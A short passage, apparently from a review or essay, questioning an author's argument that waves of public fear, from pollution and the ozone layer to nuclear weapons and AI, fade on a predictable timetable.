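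He asks only that people hear the whole argument before believing the latest prophecy, and the pattern is a good reason to do so. It is a weaker reason for calm, since some of the fears he describes faded because people acted on them. He himself writes that most wealthy countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Nuclear fear doesn't follow his timetable either. It collapsed after eighteen years and came back about fifteen years later, when relations with Moscow worsened. If popular fear of AI began with ChatGPT in 2022, as he suggests, then by his timetable it should last until the 2040s, by which time *AI 2027* expected the question to have been settled.
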